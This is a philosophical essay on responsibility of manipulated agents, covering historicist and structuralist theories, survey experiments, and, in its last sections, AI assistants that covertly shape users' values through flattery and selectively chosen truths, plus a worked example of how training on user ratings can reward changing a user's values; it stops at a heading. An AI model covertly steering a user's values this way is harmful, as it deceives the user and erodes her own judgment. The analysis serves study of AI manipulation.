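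Even if someone with no history can be responsible, it doesn't follow that Beth's history can't excuse her, as structuralists may hope to argue. Beth lost values that she had spent years forming. An instant agent has lost no such values, just as a person who has never made a promise has not broken one.

Cyr gives a stronger argument, based on real children. Every responsible person performed a first responsible act. The character she acted from was entirely a matter of luck, because she was not yet responsible for anything that had shaped it. If such a child can be responsible, and does not differ from Beth in any relevant way, then Beth can be responsible too.

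Mele answers that children have some control over their values before they are responsible for anything, because they learn from the consequences of what they do. He describes Mickey, a nice little boy on the threshold of responsibility. One night, manipulators give Mickey a rascal's values. The next morning he gleefully does something unkind, and Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him. McKenna, discussing a similar pair of children, replies that a child's first values are dumb luck however he came by them. He suggests that the content of the values may matter instead, because some values are so objectionable that they impair a child's moral agency.

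It seems unfair to blame Mickey. But Mele grants that Mickey's earlier control was too weak to make him responsible for being nice, so it is unclear why losing the results of that control should excuse him completely. The case better supports the view that he deserves less blame.

### Structuralist answers

Some structuralists hold Beth responsible. Manuel Vargas, whom Cyr quotes, discusses a version of the case in which manipulators make her evil for a single day. He thinks she is responsible for what she does that day, even if she is her old self the next, because she has the necessary control and acts with ill will. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame*, likewise argues that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to whether they are responsible.

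David Brink offers a more persuasive example. Fig has a psychosis that leaves her insufficiently responsive to reasons and falsely convinced that a certain man is a threat. Manipulation that bypasses her agency then restores her ability to respond to reasons, and she kills the man. Brink thinks she is no more excused than anyone else who kills out of dislike or distrust. His verdict is plausible, but historicists can accept it, because the manipulation gave Fig a capacity she lacked and nothing in the story suggests that her earlier values had ruled out killing.

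Cyr defends a compromise, "history-sensitive structuralism", on which a person's history can reduce her responsibility but can't by itself remove it. On this view, responsibility increases with control, and luck reduces control. Beth may have acquired her old values by luck, but years of reflection had made them partly her own work. She had no part in forming her new ones, so she is less responsible for reviewing the manuscript than Ann would be. She regains responsibility as she reflects on the new values, revises them and endorses them.

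Mele also thinks that responsibility can return. In his continuation of the story, Beth has lived with her implanted values for a year and embraces them because they support what she has always valued most, which the brainwashers did not change. Cyr asks why she couldn't have embraced them for this reason on the first morning. One answer is that she had not yet experienced the life they lead to. After a year of hard philosophical work, she can tell whether that life supports what she has always valued most.

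The compromise fits the common reaction that manipulation makes some difference in Beth's case, but it also implies that Sally deserves some blame for killing George. *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, a commentary on Mele's 2019 book, reaches a similar view by treating blame as a response to the quality of a person's will. It suggests that a sudden reversal of values can reduce blame, and that philosophers should explain away the intuition that it removes all blame.

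### Is she still the same person?

Perhaps people refuse to blame Sally because the killer is no longer Sally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes the usual assumption that someone can be responsible for a past act only if she is the person who did it. *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility* (Matheson 2018) uses questions about identity to defend structuralism. It discusses an earlier version of Sally's story, in which she is called Beth.

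In Mele's story, the psychologists leave Sally's memories alone. Matheson finds it absurd that she is merely surprised by her wish to kill. A kind person who woke with a murderer's values would be horrified, or would think she was seriously ill. Matheson proposes that a person owns an act only if it comes from a coherent set of beliefs, memories, values and plans. The test is whether a narrator who knew everything in the person's mind could tell an intelligible story about why she acted, drawing on much more than her immediate motive. Sally fails this test because her memories of a lifetime of kindness do not help explain the killing. Matheson can therefore explain why she is not responsible without appealing to how she acquired her values.

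The psychologists could remove the confusion by giving Sally false memories of a cruel life, but Matheson argues that they would then probably have created a new person. On Derek Parfit's theory, a person survives through overlapping chains of strong psychological connectedness. Connections include remembering an experience and continuing to hold a value, and connectedness is strong if at least half the usual number of connections hold from one day to the next. Replacing Sally's values and memories in one night would break the chain. Matheson concludes that the killer may be fully responsible, while the kind woman who went to bed is not.

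Someone can believe that Sally is the same human being after the psychologists change her and still call the earlier and later Sally *practically* distinct, meaning that they differ too much for it to make sense to blame one for what the other did. If the psychologists restored Sally the next day, it would seem wrong to punish her for what she did while changed.

This explains well why nobody should blame the restored Sally, but not what the killer deserves on the afternoon of the murder. On that question, Matheson's view has an odd result. The killer is innocent if the psychologists implant just enough to make her kill, but guilty if they also forge a past to match. The objection also has little bearing on the philosopher Beth, who loses her old priorities but keeps her memories, most of her beliefs and presumably her friends. That is surely more than half of the usual connections.

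Matheson (2023), in *Self-Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, observes that a person's character can change entirely without her going out of existence, provided that it changes gradually. His example is Tracy, who at 25 wants revenge on a man named George. She builds a machine that will make her kill him in fifty years' time if she hasn't already, and erases her memory of it. Over the next decade she slowly becomes kind, and she marries George. When she is 75, the machine gives her an irresistible desire to kill George, and she acts on it.

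Tracy is the same person throughout, yet she doesn't seem fully responsible at 75 for carrying out the plan. Matheson explains this by saying that the young Tracy and the old one are practically distinct. But Tracy acts on an irresistible desire that is foreign to the character she has developed, whereas a person whom a manipulator has slowly made cruel acts from the character she now has. Her distance from her earlier self doesn't excuse her now, though it might excuse that earlier self.

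### A patient dean

Suppose the dean never hires brainwashers. Beth works 40 hours a week. At any time she can accept working up to four hours more than she is used to, but thinks a larger increase would spoil her life. Each term the dean arranges something that makes philosophy look slightly more attractive, such as an invitation to a good conference or praise for a paper she wrote on a Sunday. Each term Beth thinks it over and decides to work four more hours a week. After eleven terms she works 84 hours a week, as many as Ann.

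Let $V_0$ be her values at the start and $V_k$ her values after $k$ terms. Let $A(V, V')$ mean that someone with values $V$ would, on reflection, accept coming to have values $V'$. Then:

$$A(V_{k-1}, V_k) \text{ for every } k \text{ from 1 to 11, but not } A(V_0, V_{11})$$

Beth approved every step, but from the second step onwards she used standards that the earlier steps had altered. She would have rejected an 84-hour week by her original standards, but she never had to consider one while she still held them.

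A person can't be excused just because her earlier self would have rejected her current values, since ordinary people change in the same way. A teenager who sees no point in poetry may come to love it through a series of small discoveries, though at fifteen she might have been appalled to learn that she would. Under a rule that a person's earlier self must approve the final result, most good education would count as manipulation.

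Mele's 2019 condition doesn't apply to the slow Beth because it requires very recent manipulation and a transformation that is both sudden and radical. By contrast, Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, counts a change as radical if several of a person's core values change, and notes that people can change gradually or swiftly. Mele's first clause is also a problem, because by the last term Beth's values have been shifting for years toward acceptance of the next step.

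It doesn't follow that Mele must hold her responsible. He offers the condition as sufficient for an excuse but doesn't say it is necessary. He also excuses Mike, a little rascal to whom manipulators give a nice boy's values, although Mike doesn't meet the condition. Mele excuses him because the new values are very unlike the old ones and because Mike would have had no chance of doing the good deed without the manipulation. Both reasons could also apply to the slow Beth.

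A historicist might therefore want to delete the words about time. But these words allow a person to become responsible again, as Beth does after a year with her implanted values. Without them, she might have an excuse for the rest of her life. Slow manipulation, however, happens during the same months in which reflection is supposed to make the new values the person's own.

Mele's continuation of the story suggests a way to tell these apart. After a year, Beth judges the implanted values by something the brainwashers left alone. The patient dean may also leave some of her values alone. If he changes only her taste for work and she still cares about her children, she can ask each term how the extra hours affect them. If he also gradually persuades her that children do best when their parents leave them to themselves, she loses that check. The proposed test is whether she kept enough unaltered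 values to notice the change and object to it. Speed matters only because a slow manipulator has more time to alter those values too.

On a standard structuralist view, she is as responsible as Ann. The same seems true on Matheson's test for coherence, since her memories now explain how she came to work so much. Fischer and Ravizza would probably agree, because at each step she used ordinary deliberation, which she had long since made her own. They could object that her evidence about herself left out the dean, but their requirement about evidence is too undeveloped to settle this. On Cyr's view, she is less responsible than Ann but more responsible than the brainwashed Beth, because she had some control over every step but the dean influenced which steps she would consider. This seems the most plausible verdict, though Cyr's theory does not specify how much less she deserves than Ann.

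### Whether small influences add up

The dean could also use subliminal messages, each of which makes Beth like philosophy very slightly more. Each message would bypass her reflection, but only a little.

De Marco argues that the effects of bypassing come in degrees. Influences differ in how many attitudes they change, how strongly they change them, and how central the affected values are. They also differ in how much opportunity they leave the person to assess the result and how much ability to act otherwise. De Marco suggests that responsibility may fall as these effects grow. This would let historicists answer an objection from Cyr, who imagines a series of cases from Carl's snack to full brainwashing. If Carl is fully responsible and the brainwashed person isn't responsible at all, a theory without degrees has to put a sharp break somewhere in between.

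De Marco also considers Plum in a world where a machine sends out radio signals that affect him throughout his life. If each signal is weak and Plum keeps his control when he acts, De Marco thinks it is not clear that Plum lacks responsibility, since the signals may be no different from marketing, product design or the small prompts called nudges.

This is reasonable for the case De Marco describes, but it doesn't apply to the dean. De Marco stipulates that the values Plum acquires do not result from a radical reversal. The original machine also sends its signals at random, and random influences largely cancel out. Suppose each signal moves a value one unit up or down with equal probability. After $n$ signals, the value will typically be about $\sqrt{n}$ units from where it began, whereas $n$ signals in the same direction move it $n$ units. With one signal a day for a thousand days, the value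 moves about 32 units in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

Carl's case is a poor guide for a similar reason. His urge disappears once he has eaten the snack or refused it, so he is unchanged when the next day's message arrives. Each small change in Beth's values lasts, and the next message adds to it. The messages may therefore be harmful together even if each is harmless alone. Someone who thinks bypassing matters should ask how much of the total change in Beth's values came from her own assessment. In the subliminal case very little of it did, so she has nearly as good an excuse as if the dean had changed her values overnight.

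Bypassing is harder to find when the dean gives Beth only honest praise and real opportunities, because she uses her capacities every term. A historicist could reply that people can also step back and assess how much they have changed, and that a slow manipulator relies on their not doing so. But nobody prevented Beth from looking back, and people who change without any dean seldom do so either. Her excuse in this version is weak. It is stronger if the dean hid something she would have wanted to consider, but much of the excuse then comes from the deception.

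### Education, conversion and indoctrination

Any theory on which history matters has to avoid implying that an ordinary upbringing excuses everyone. A child acquires her first values before she can assess them, so if bypassing were enough for an excuse, nobody could ever begin to be responsible. Mele accepts that a person can be responsible for an act even if she is not responsible for any part of the inner condition behind it. He suggests that a weaker claim might be true, namely that she then lacks full-blown responsibility. This fits the way adults blame a five-year-old a little for hitting a playmate.

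Religious conversion is a harder test, because it can be as sudden and radical as anything brainwashers do. Cyr imagines a despicable man who suddenly converts and then does something good. Cyr thinks the man deserves some credit for it, but significantly less than someone who had worked to become good. A historicist who finds no relevant difference between this man and the brainwashed Beth has to say he deserves no credit.

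There may well be a difference. Mele contrasts implanting values in Chuck, a murderer, with giving him a vivid vision of Plato's Form of the Good for a day. Mele doesn't say whether Chuck would be responsible for his good deeds after the vision, but insists it is very different from implanting values. A vision at least gives Chuck something he can take as a reason to change. A convert who finds such a reason in his experience has used his capacity to assess his values, however quickly he did it. If the experience simply left him with new values, he is more like Natalie after the storm.

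Matheson has to treat conversion differently because coherence matters to his account. He suggests that if psychologists gave Sally a single false memory of a conversion, she would arguably own the killing, as Saint Paul owned what he did after the road to Damascus. But it is hard to accept that this further tampering could turn an innocent woman into a murderer.

Indoctrination resembles the patient dean's work. A sect may first teach a recruit that its leader is wise, then that doubting him is a weakness, and finally that outsiders criticise him out of malice. She may think about each lesson before accepting it, but each one removes a reason she could have used against the next. A mathematics student's standards also change, since she learns to reject arguments that used to convince her. But she can later use what she has learned to show that her teacher made a mistake, whereas the recruit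 has learned to discount the evidence that would show that the leader is wrong.

Structuralists can recognise some of this damage from the recruit's present psychology alone. If she can no longer take in certain reasons, she may fail Fischer and Ravizza's test of receptivity when she acts. Historicists and structuralists disagree more sharply about a person who was steered just as deliberately but still responds to reasons as well as anyone else. Structuralists can find no impairment in her, so any excuse she has must come from the way her values changed.

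## What experiments show about judgments of manipulated people

Philosophers on both sides of these disputes appeal to what people would say about Plum, Sally or Beth. Experimental philosophers and psychologists have put similar cases to thousands of people, most of whom have no theory of free will to defend.

### Why the argument needs intuitions

Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, doubts that an incompatibilist could defend the manipulation argument without appealing to anyone's reaction to the story. A defense that relied on general arguments such as the Consequence Argument would not need the manipulating neuroscientists in the story. If manipulation cases are to provide independent evidence, most of it therefore has to come from people's intuitions about the victim.

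Most philosophers on both sides expect people to think the victim is unfree. They disagree about which feature of the story causes this reaction. Incompatibilists think people notice that the victim isn't the ultimate source of his values. Many compatibilists think people suspect that the manipulation damaged his mind. Sripada argues that philosophers can't settle this by reflection alone, because people picture the same story differently and are bad at identifying what caused their own reactions. A survey can vary one feature of a story and measure how much the answers change.

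Surveys can test a philosopher's claim that an intuition is widely shared or has a particular source, but they can't show that Plum deserves blame, since most people could be wrong about him. The answers also depend a lot on how the question is worded. *Experimental Philosophy and the Problem of Free Will* (2011) reports that people tend to say determinism would rule out responsibility when the question is abstract, but the opposite when it is about a concrete wrongdoer. *Traditional and Experimental Approaches to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2016), by Pereboom and Gunnar Björnsson, argues that designing and interpreting such experiments is as difficult as assessing the traditional arguments.

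### Bill and Dr. Z

Sripada gave 240 people a story about Bill, who hates Mrs. White. Bill thinks carefully about his desires and values, decides to kill her, does so, and afterwards wholeheartedly endorses it. Dr. Z, an expert at indoctrination, had planned to take an infant from an orphanage and script his upbringing so that he would grow up to kill her. Half the participants read that Dr. Z carried out this plan on Bill, who never found out. The other half read that another family adopted Bill first, and that he came to hate Mrs. White purely by chance.

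When Dr. Z had not interfered, 91% of participants agreed that Bill killed Mrs. White of his own free will, compared with 36% when Dr. Z had interfered. Participants also rated statements about whether Bill's information was corrupted, for example that he acted on falsehoods about Mrs. White or never learned why killing is wrong. Other statements concerned damage to his "deep self", for example that the killing did not reflect who he truly was deep down.

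Sripada then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the drop in free-will ratings these beliefs about damage could explain. In the simplest version, let $a$ be the amount by which Dr. Z's interference changes people's belief that Bill is damaged. Let $b$ be the amount by which a one-point change in that belief changes the free-will rating, when the version of the story is held fixed. The total effect $T$ is then the sum of an indirect effect, which runs through the belief, and a direct effect $D$:

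$$T = ab + D$$

The indirect routes through the two kinds of damage accounted for 82% of the total effect, and the direct effect was not statistically significant. Sripada concludes, as compatibilists had suggested, that people think Bill is unfree because they think Dr. Z damaged him.

In a second study, 120 people read the manipulated version with an extra paragraph saying that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs. White and was not driven by an irresistible impulse. Agreement that he acted of his own free will rose, as Sripada predicted, to 66%, but this was still well below 91%. Average agreement with the statements about corrupted information fell from 63% to 30%, but agreement with those about the deep self fell only from 38% to 32%.

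### Which judgment comes first

In *Outsourcing the deep self*, Björnsson argues that Sripada's statements about the deep self did not measure what they were meant to measure. One was that Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to", and another was that Dr. Z constrained him. A participant could agree with either because she thought Dr. Z was the real source of the killing, which is the incompatibilist's explanation. People might also first decide that Bill isn't responsible and then express this by saying that the killing doesn't reflect the real Bill.

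Björnsson repeated the experiment with 361 people and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed two checks on how they had read the story. The new deep-self statements did not mention Dr. Z. Björnsson also replaced a statement about control with one about whether Bill deserved punishment, and added a statement that factors outside Bill's control ultimately explained the killing. The direct effect was significant and accounted for 43% of the total effect.

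To investigate the order of the judgments, Björnsson compared statistical models in which different judgments influence one another. The comparison used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity, with lower scores being better. If two models are equally plausible at the outset, the odds in favour of the better one are roughly

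$$e^{\Delta \mathrm{BIC}/2}$$

where $\Delta \mathrm{BIC}$ is the difference between their scores. The best model overall scored about 9.4 points better than the best model in which judgments about the deep self came first, as Sripada's explanation requires. That gives odds of more than 100 to 1. In the best model, participants' judgments about Bill's freedom and responsibility influenced their judgments about his deep self.

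These odds are less decisive than they sound, because Björnsson randomized only which of the two versions of the story each person got. He inferred the order of the other judgments from correlations among answers each person gave in one sitting. The result also depends on the wording. When Björnsson reanalysed Sripada's original data, the models in which deep-self judgments came first did better, as Sripada had supposed, although the data also favoured a direct effect.

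A direct effect doesn't establish the incompatibilist explanation either, since it includes every influence that the researchers didn't measure. Björnsson acknowledges that participants may have been responding to something else that compatibilists can accept as an excuse, such as the way Bill acquired his values or the fact that another person intended the result. The added statement about factors outside Bill's control is more direct evidence, because in the best model about half of the effect on judgments of moral responsibility ran through it. But a historicist could agree with that statement too, since Dr. Z's scheme was outside Bill's control. Björnsson's experiment seriously weakens Sripada's claim that suspected damage explains nearly everything, but it leaves several other explanations open.

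### The manipulator's intentions

In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw tested whether another person's intention is enough to reduce blame. In their first study, 78 participants read about hungry workers who raid a village, steal food and kill people. In one version, the workers' government has deliberately caused the food shortage to bring about such an attack. In the other, it has caused the shortage by accident. The workers face the same shortage in both versions and know nothing of any plot. Participants rated how much they agreed that the workers should be blamed. Average agreement was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when it was deliberate.

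In both versions of a second study, with 334 participants, the government planned for the workers to attack a village called Shaki. The workers attacked Shaki in one version and a different village in the other. Participants blamed the government equally in both versions, but blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked the intended village (3.89 against 4.27). This difference is strange because the workers didn't know which village the government wanted them to attack.

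One possible explanation is that anger at the manipulator leaves less blame for the victim, which would help hard-liners who think people misjudge Plum. Phillips and Shaw tested this with four different stories and 405 participants. Participants' judgments of how wrongly the manipulator had acted did not account for the drop in blame, but their belief that the manipulator had *made* the other person act accounted for part of it. In a further study, participants thought the hardship itself had the same influence on the workers whether or not anyone had created it deliberately. They seem to have thought the government was controlling the workers from a distance.

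But the government only makes the workers hungry and lets them hear where there is food. It doesn't change what they value. The experiments show that a hidden intention can reduce blame even when nobody has altered the person's values, but they don't measure how much altering those values would further reduce it.

### Adding one feature at a time

In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) separated the features of manipulation in seven experiments with 480 participants each. They used six stories about chains of events that end in a death. In one, something falls from a skyscraper into a cup of coffee in front of a businessman. He jumps up and knocks over the table, and a man named Cedric falls backwards and dies. The researchers added one feature at a time and combined ratings of the businessman's free will,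 moral responsibility, blameworthiness and causal role into a score from 1 to 7.

People's judgments of the businessman did not differ significantly according to whether a human or something non-human started the chain, whether a tourist dropped the object on purpose, or whether the tourist foresaw the businessman's reaction. His score fell from 4.93 when the tourist merely foresaw that he would jump up to 4.53 when the tourist wanted him to. When the businessman himself meant to kill Cedric, his score fell from 5.44 to 4.87 if the tourist also wanted Cedric dead.

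The largest drop by far came from changing the tourist's method. In one version the tourist drops a nut into the coffee, knowing that the businessman would rather kill somebody than be scalded. In the other the tourist drops in a pill that makes the businessman want to kill. Murray and Lombrozo count only the second method as bypassing. Across the six stories, the score of someone who meant to kill fell from 5.42 to 3.63 when the manipulator used bypassing. Among the versions in which he meant to kill, the average was below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in those with bypassing.

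Another result suggests that bypassing is special. In several of the experiments, the second person's intention to kill also lowered the score of the person who had started the chain. Manipulation can't explain this, since the businessman doesn't influence the tourist. People seem to hold anyone in a chain somewhat less responsible when someone else in it intends the same result. But when the researchers introduced bypassing, the first person's conduct affected judgments of the second much more than the reverse.

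Murray and Lombrozo think this means that ordinary intuitions never support both premises of the manipulation argument at once. If the story includes bypassing, people excuse the victim, but he then differs from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, whose deliberation does affect what she does. If the story doesn't include bypassing, people don't excuse him.

The dilemma is a problem for anyone who defends the argument with stories about mind control, but the experiments don't include a case like Ernie's or the version of Plum's case in which neuroscientists program him at birth. The drug makes the businessman "desperately want to kill someone". Murray and Lombrozo note that a manipulator must usually make an implanted desire strong enough to overpower the victim's other desires. Participants may therefore have thought that the businessman could not resist, and most compatibilists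 would excuse him if so. Pereboom stipulates that Plum could resist. The experiments also never compare the drug with an equally powerful influence that nobody intended, so they can't show whether people would excuse Natalie, whom a storm turned into a killer, as readily as the businessman.

To explain their results, Murray and Lombrozo propose that people hold someone more responsible for an outcome the more reliably it depends on her. They also propose that a manipulator's intention makes the outcome depend more on the manipulator and less on the victim. If they are right, many people already judge roughly as Deery and Nahmias recommend in their account of the source of an act.

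### Tests of Plum himself

Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's 2001 cases. According to Murray and Lombrozo's summary, ratings of Plum's free will, responsibility and blame differed significantly among all four cases. The average fell below the midpoint only when neuroscientists manipulated Plum directly and intentionally. For two of the other cases, Björnsson gives averages on a seven-point scale of 4.28 for the one most like Plum's programming at birth and 4.91 for the one in which his culture shaped him.

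The figure of 4.28 is a problem for Pereboom, who thinks that the case of the programmed Plum alone refutes compatibilism, because people seem almost evenly divided about Plum, or unsure. The figure for culture is less of a problem, because Pereboom relies on readers changing their first verdict after comparing the cases, and participants who rated only one story did not have to compare them.

Feltz also replaced the neuroscientists with a brain tumour. The tumour reduced the responsibility participants attributed to Plum significantly less than intentional manipulation did. These participants would apparently disagree with Pereboom about the machine that nobody designed, and soft-liners can cite the result as evidence that people treat another agent's involvement as relevant to responsibility.

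### Where the studies disagree

Sripada and Björnsson used the same story but disagree about why people excuse Bill. Their disagreement comes from differences in the statements they asked participants to rate and in how they modelled the answers. Björnsson's statements are better because the ones meant to measure something about the victim don't mention the manipulator.

By contrast, differences between the stories probably explain much of the disagreement about whether the victim is responsible at all. Average ratings fall below the midpoint when the manipulator uses a mind-altering drug or controls Plum directly, but mostly not when Dr. Z scripts Bill's whole childhood. In Björnsson's experiment, the average for Bill's free will, responsibility and desert fell from 6.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Sripada's participants rated Bill's free will close to the midpoint, but on average they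 leaned towards holding him morally responsible. The manipulation argument therefore has its clearest popular support in the cases where it is most doubtful that the victim meets the compatibilists' conditions.

Björnsson replies that averages can hide a large change. The proportion of participants whose answers averaged at least "agree" on whether Bill was free, responsible and deserving of punishment fell from 92% to 36%. Some of the remaining agreement may also concern something weaker than basic desert, since people can say that a killer deserves punishment because they want to deter others. This caution is reasonable, but most participants in these studies seem to judge the manipulated person less responsible rather than not responsible at all, and Todd and Khoury reached a stalemate over this kind of judgment.

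The story of Bill is also an imperfect test because participants aren't told that his world is deterministic. In the version without manipulation, Bill comes to hate Mrs. White by chance, so participants never compare the manipulated Bill with an ordinary man whose genes and upbringing determined what he did. Björnsson suspects that ratings would fall further if the manipulation were explicitly deterministic. But describing determinism to participants also causes problems. As Björnsson recounts, Murray and Nahmias argued that people often take determinism to mean that a person's beliefs and desires have no effect on what she does, and deny that she is free because of this mistake. Rose and Nichols found evidence that people instead first decide that she isn't free and then say that her beliefs and desires have no effect.

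Every deliberate manipulator in Murray and Lombrozo's stories was human. Some of the non-human causes were robots, but they set off the chain of events by accident, so the experiments don't test how people would judge someone whom an AI system had deliberately steered. If the system worked through months of conversation rather than anything like a drug, the closest of these cases would be Bill's, though the match is imperfect because Dr. Z began when Bill was an infant, whereas an adult user already has values with which to resist.

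## When influence by an AI counts as covert shaping of values

An AI assistant that talks with someone every evening for months is more like the patient dean than Dr. Z. Suppose Ana, who lied to get out of carrying her brother's furniture, starts telling an assistant about her days. It praises her whenever she puts herself first and responds rather flatly when she talks about helping him. After six months she no longer cares much whether he needs her. This looks like covert value shaping, meaning a lasting change in what a person cares about, produced by an influence whose aim or workings are hidden from that person. But the dean knew what he was doing, whereas the assistant's behaviour may come from a training process in which nobody thought about Ana's brother or meant to change her.

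### Definitions of AI manipulation

Manipulation that a system's designers never intended is the subject of an early analysis by Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They sort possible definitions by four features:

- *Incentive.* A system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so increases its reward in training, where the reward is the score that training tries to raise.
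- *Intent.* A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- *Covertness.* This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is attempting to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- *Harm.* On one proposal, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it.

Incentives, intent and harm are each difficult to use in a definition of manipulation. An incentive to manipulate isn't sufficient, because a system may never learn to act on it. It isn't necessary either, since a system with random settings could manipulate somebody by chance. If the definition doesn't require intent, it will count a harmful, covert message as manipulation even when a system tries it only once while exploring at random. Requiring intent creates the need for a way to detect it, and researchers haven't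 agreed on one. Judging harm involves deciding which changes in a person are for the worse, which is often a political question.

Definitions from 2025 and 2026 still differ on intent. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) counts only influence that somebody intentionally designed to bypass a person's reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse, which suggests that the manipulator is a person using the AI against others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, but doesn't say whose goal it must be.

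Two papers focus on the objective. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes manipulation as covert optimisation for an objective that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect, and treats whether the influence is wrong as a separate question. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as an AI system covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards a hidden objective. Neither definition mentions a designer's intention, so both could apply to Ana's assistant.

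None of these definitions distinguishes changing someone's values from changing their beliefs, so covert value shaping is at most a special case of what they describe. Covert value shaping also needn't be harmful. If the assistant had secretly made Ana more generous to her brother, it would still have shaped her values covertly.

### What has to be hidden

The best-known argument that manipulation must be hidden comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019). They imagine someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, they haven't manipulated her, because she can see what they are doing and take it into account. But suppose other friends, who know she worries about her weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she stays sober. These friends have manipulated her because they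 steered her deliberation without her noticing, even though she would agree that the decision was a better one.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies with cases of manipulation that isn't hidden. In one, Zaire works in online marketing and knows exactly how advertisers target people. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

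Susser and colleagues say that a person who is openly tempted has been coerced if she can't resist, and persuaded by bad reasons if she can resist but doesn't. This works fairly well for a martini, which a person accepts or refuses on a particular evening. It fits Zaire badly, because she never decides to want children more, and there is no moment when she could have refused.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, an act no longer counts as manipulation once the victim sees through it. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride behaves the same way whether or not the buyer notices. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which only have to be likely to succeed. The objection also matters less for Ana's responsibility, which depends more on what happened to her than on how one should judge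 the assistant. If she notices what the assistant is doing, she has a chance to assess the change in herself.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons she has to do so. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, argues instead that manipulation works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. Noggle's examples include flattery and open tactics such as nagging.

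Covert value shaping is covert by definition, so even with these accounts, we still need to say what must be hidden. Not knowing some detail of how the influence works can't be enough, because then every influence by an AI would be covert. As Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper, users may not know how a system makes its decisions, how developers trained it, or even that it is running, and its designers don't fully understand it either.

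The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a version of this problem when he asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it needn't, because smokers can guess roughly why the warnings are there and what they do. The warnings would be manipulative if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for them to turn smokers into drinkers. By the same standard, the assistant's influence on Ana is covert if her reasonable assumptions about that influence would mislead her about how it affects her values.

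### A flatterer that admits it

Suppose the company discloses on the assistant's opening screen that it earns more when people keep talking to the assistant, and that the assistant compliments them for this reason. Ana reads and understands the notice and keeps using the assistant, and six months later she has lost interest in her brother anyway.

On the hidden-influence account, the company hasn't manipulated Ana into coming back, because she knows why the assistant flatters her. She doesn't know that the flattery is also changing how she feels about her brother. But Susser and colleagues count hidden influence as manipulation only if the manipulator intends to hide it. If nobody at the company foresaw this effect, nobody meant to hide it, so the account doesn't count it as manipulation.

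On Klenk's account, the flattery is manipulative despite the notice, because the company wants Ana to come back and isn't concerned with whether the compliments show her any reason to. But the company has no aim for her feelings about her brother, so Klenk's definition doesn't apply to the change in those feelings. Noggle's account comes closer to covering that change, since months of excessive praise could give Ana a mistaken view of what she owes other people.

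Ana's assistant therefore shapes her values covertly whether or not it manipulates her. It disclosed one aim, but it also changed her values, which she had no reason to expect. If the company knew that people who use the assistant for months tend to care less about their families, a better notice would say so. If Ana read that and continued, the influence would no longer be covert, though Zaire's case suggests that it might still change her values.

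### Route and duration

The route also affects how far the change was Ana's own doing. If the assistant argued openly that she owes her brother very little, and she thought about it and agreed, it would have persuaded her. Flattery gives her much less to assess. The selective use of truth falls between the two. In an example from the 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real crashes. An assistant could remind Ana of every time her brother let her down and never mention the night he drove to help her move. She would be using her own judgment, but on a sample that somebody or something else had selected.

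The change must also last. If Ana is cool towards her brother for only an hour after each conversation, the assistant has affected her mood rather than her values. One could test this by taking the assistant away for a month and seeing whether her concern for him returns. Even if it doesn't, the assistant may not be the cause, since siblings often drift apart. To measure the assistant's influence, one has to compare how Ana changed with how she would have changed without it. Nobody can observe both for a single person, so researchers have to estimate the difference by comparing groups.

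### How training can reward a change of values

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different behaviours and an algorithm strengthens those that led to higher scores. Suppose developers train an assistant this way. A user rates each evening's conversation out of 10, and the assistant's score is the sum of these ratings.

With Ana, the assistant could serve the values she already has, for instance by helping her find time for her brother. She gives this a steady 6. Or it could praise her for putting herself first. This embarrasses her at first and earns only 4, but each evening of it makes her like it a little more, so the rating rises by one point every evening until it reaches 10. The totals are:

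| Evenings | Serving her present values | Changing her values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 15 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 60 | 79 |
| 30 | 180 | 279 |

If the developers add up the ratings over thirty evenings, training strongly favours changing her values. The scoring rule doesn't refer to her brother or her values, and nobody has to want her to change. Her ratings are honest throughout. By the second week she really does enjoy the conversations more, so the assistant would score very well in a survey of user satisfaction.

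An incentive like this doesn't guarantee the behaviour. During training, the system has to find the second strategy by chance and keep using it long enough for the later ratings to make up for the early ones. An assistant could also change Ana's values without any incentive to do so. Developers often train language models on ratings from hired annotators, which can reward flattery if the annotators like it. The model might then flatter Ana too, and her values might change even though the annotators' values never did. Language models can also learn manipulative ways of talking by imitating the human writing they are trained on.

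### Reward functions that change

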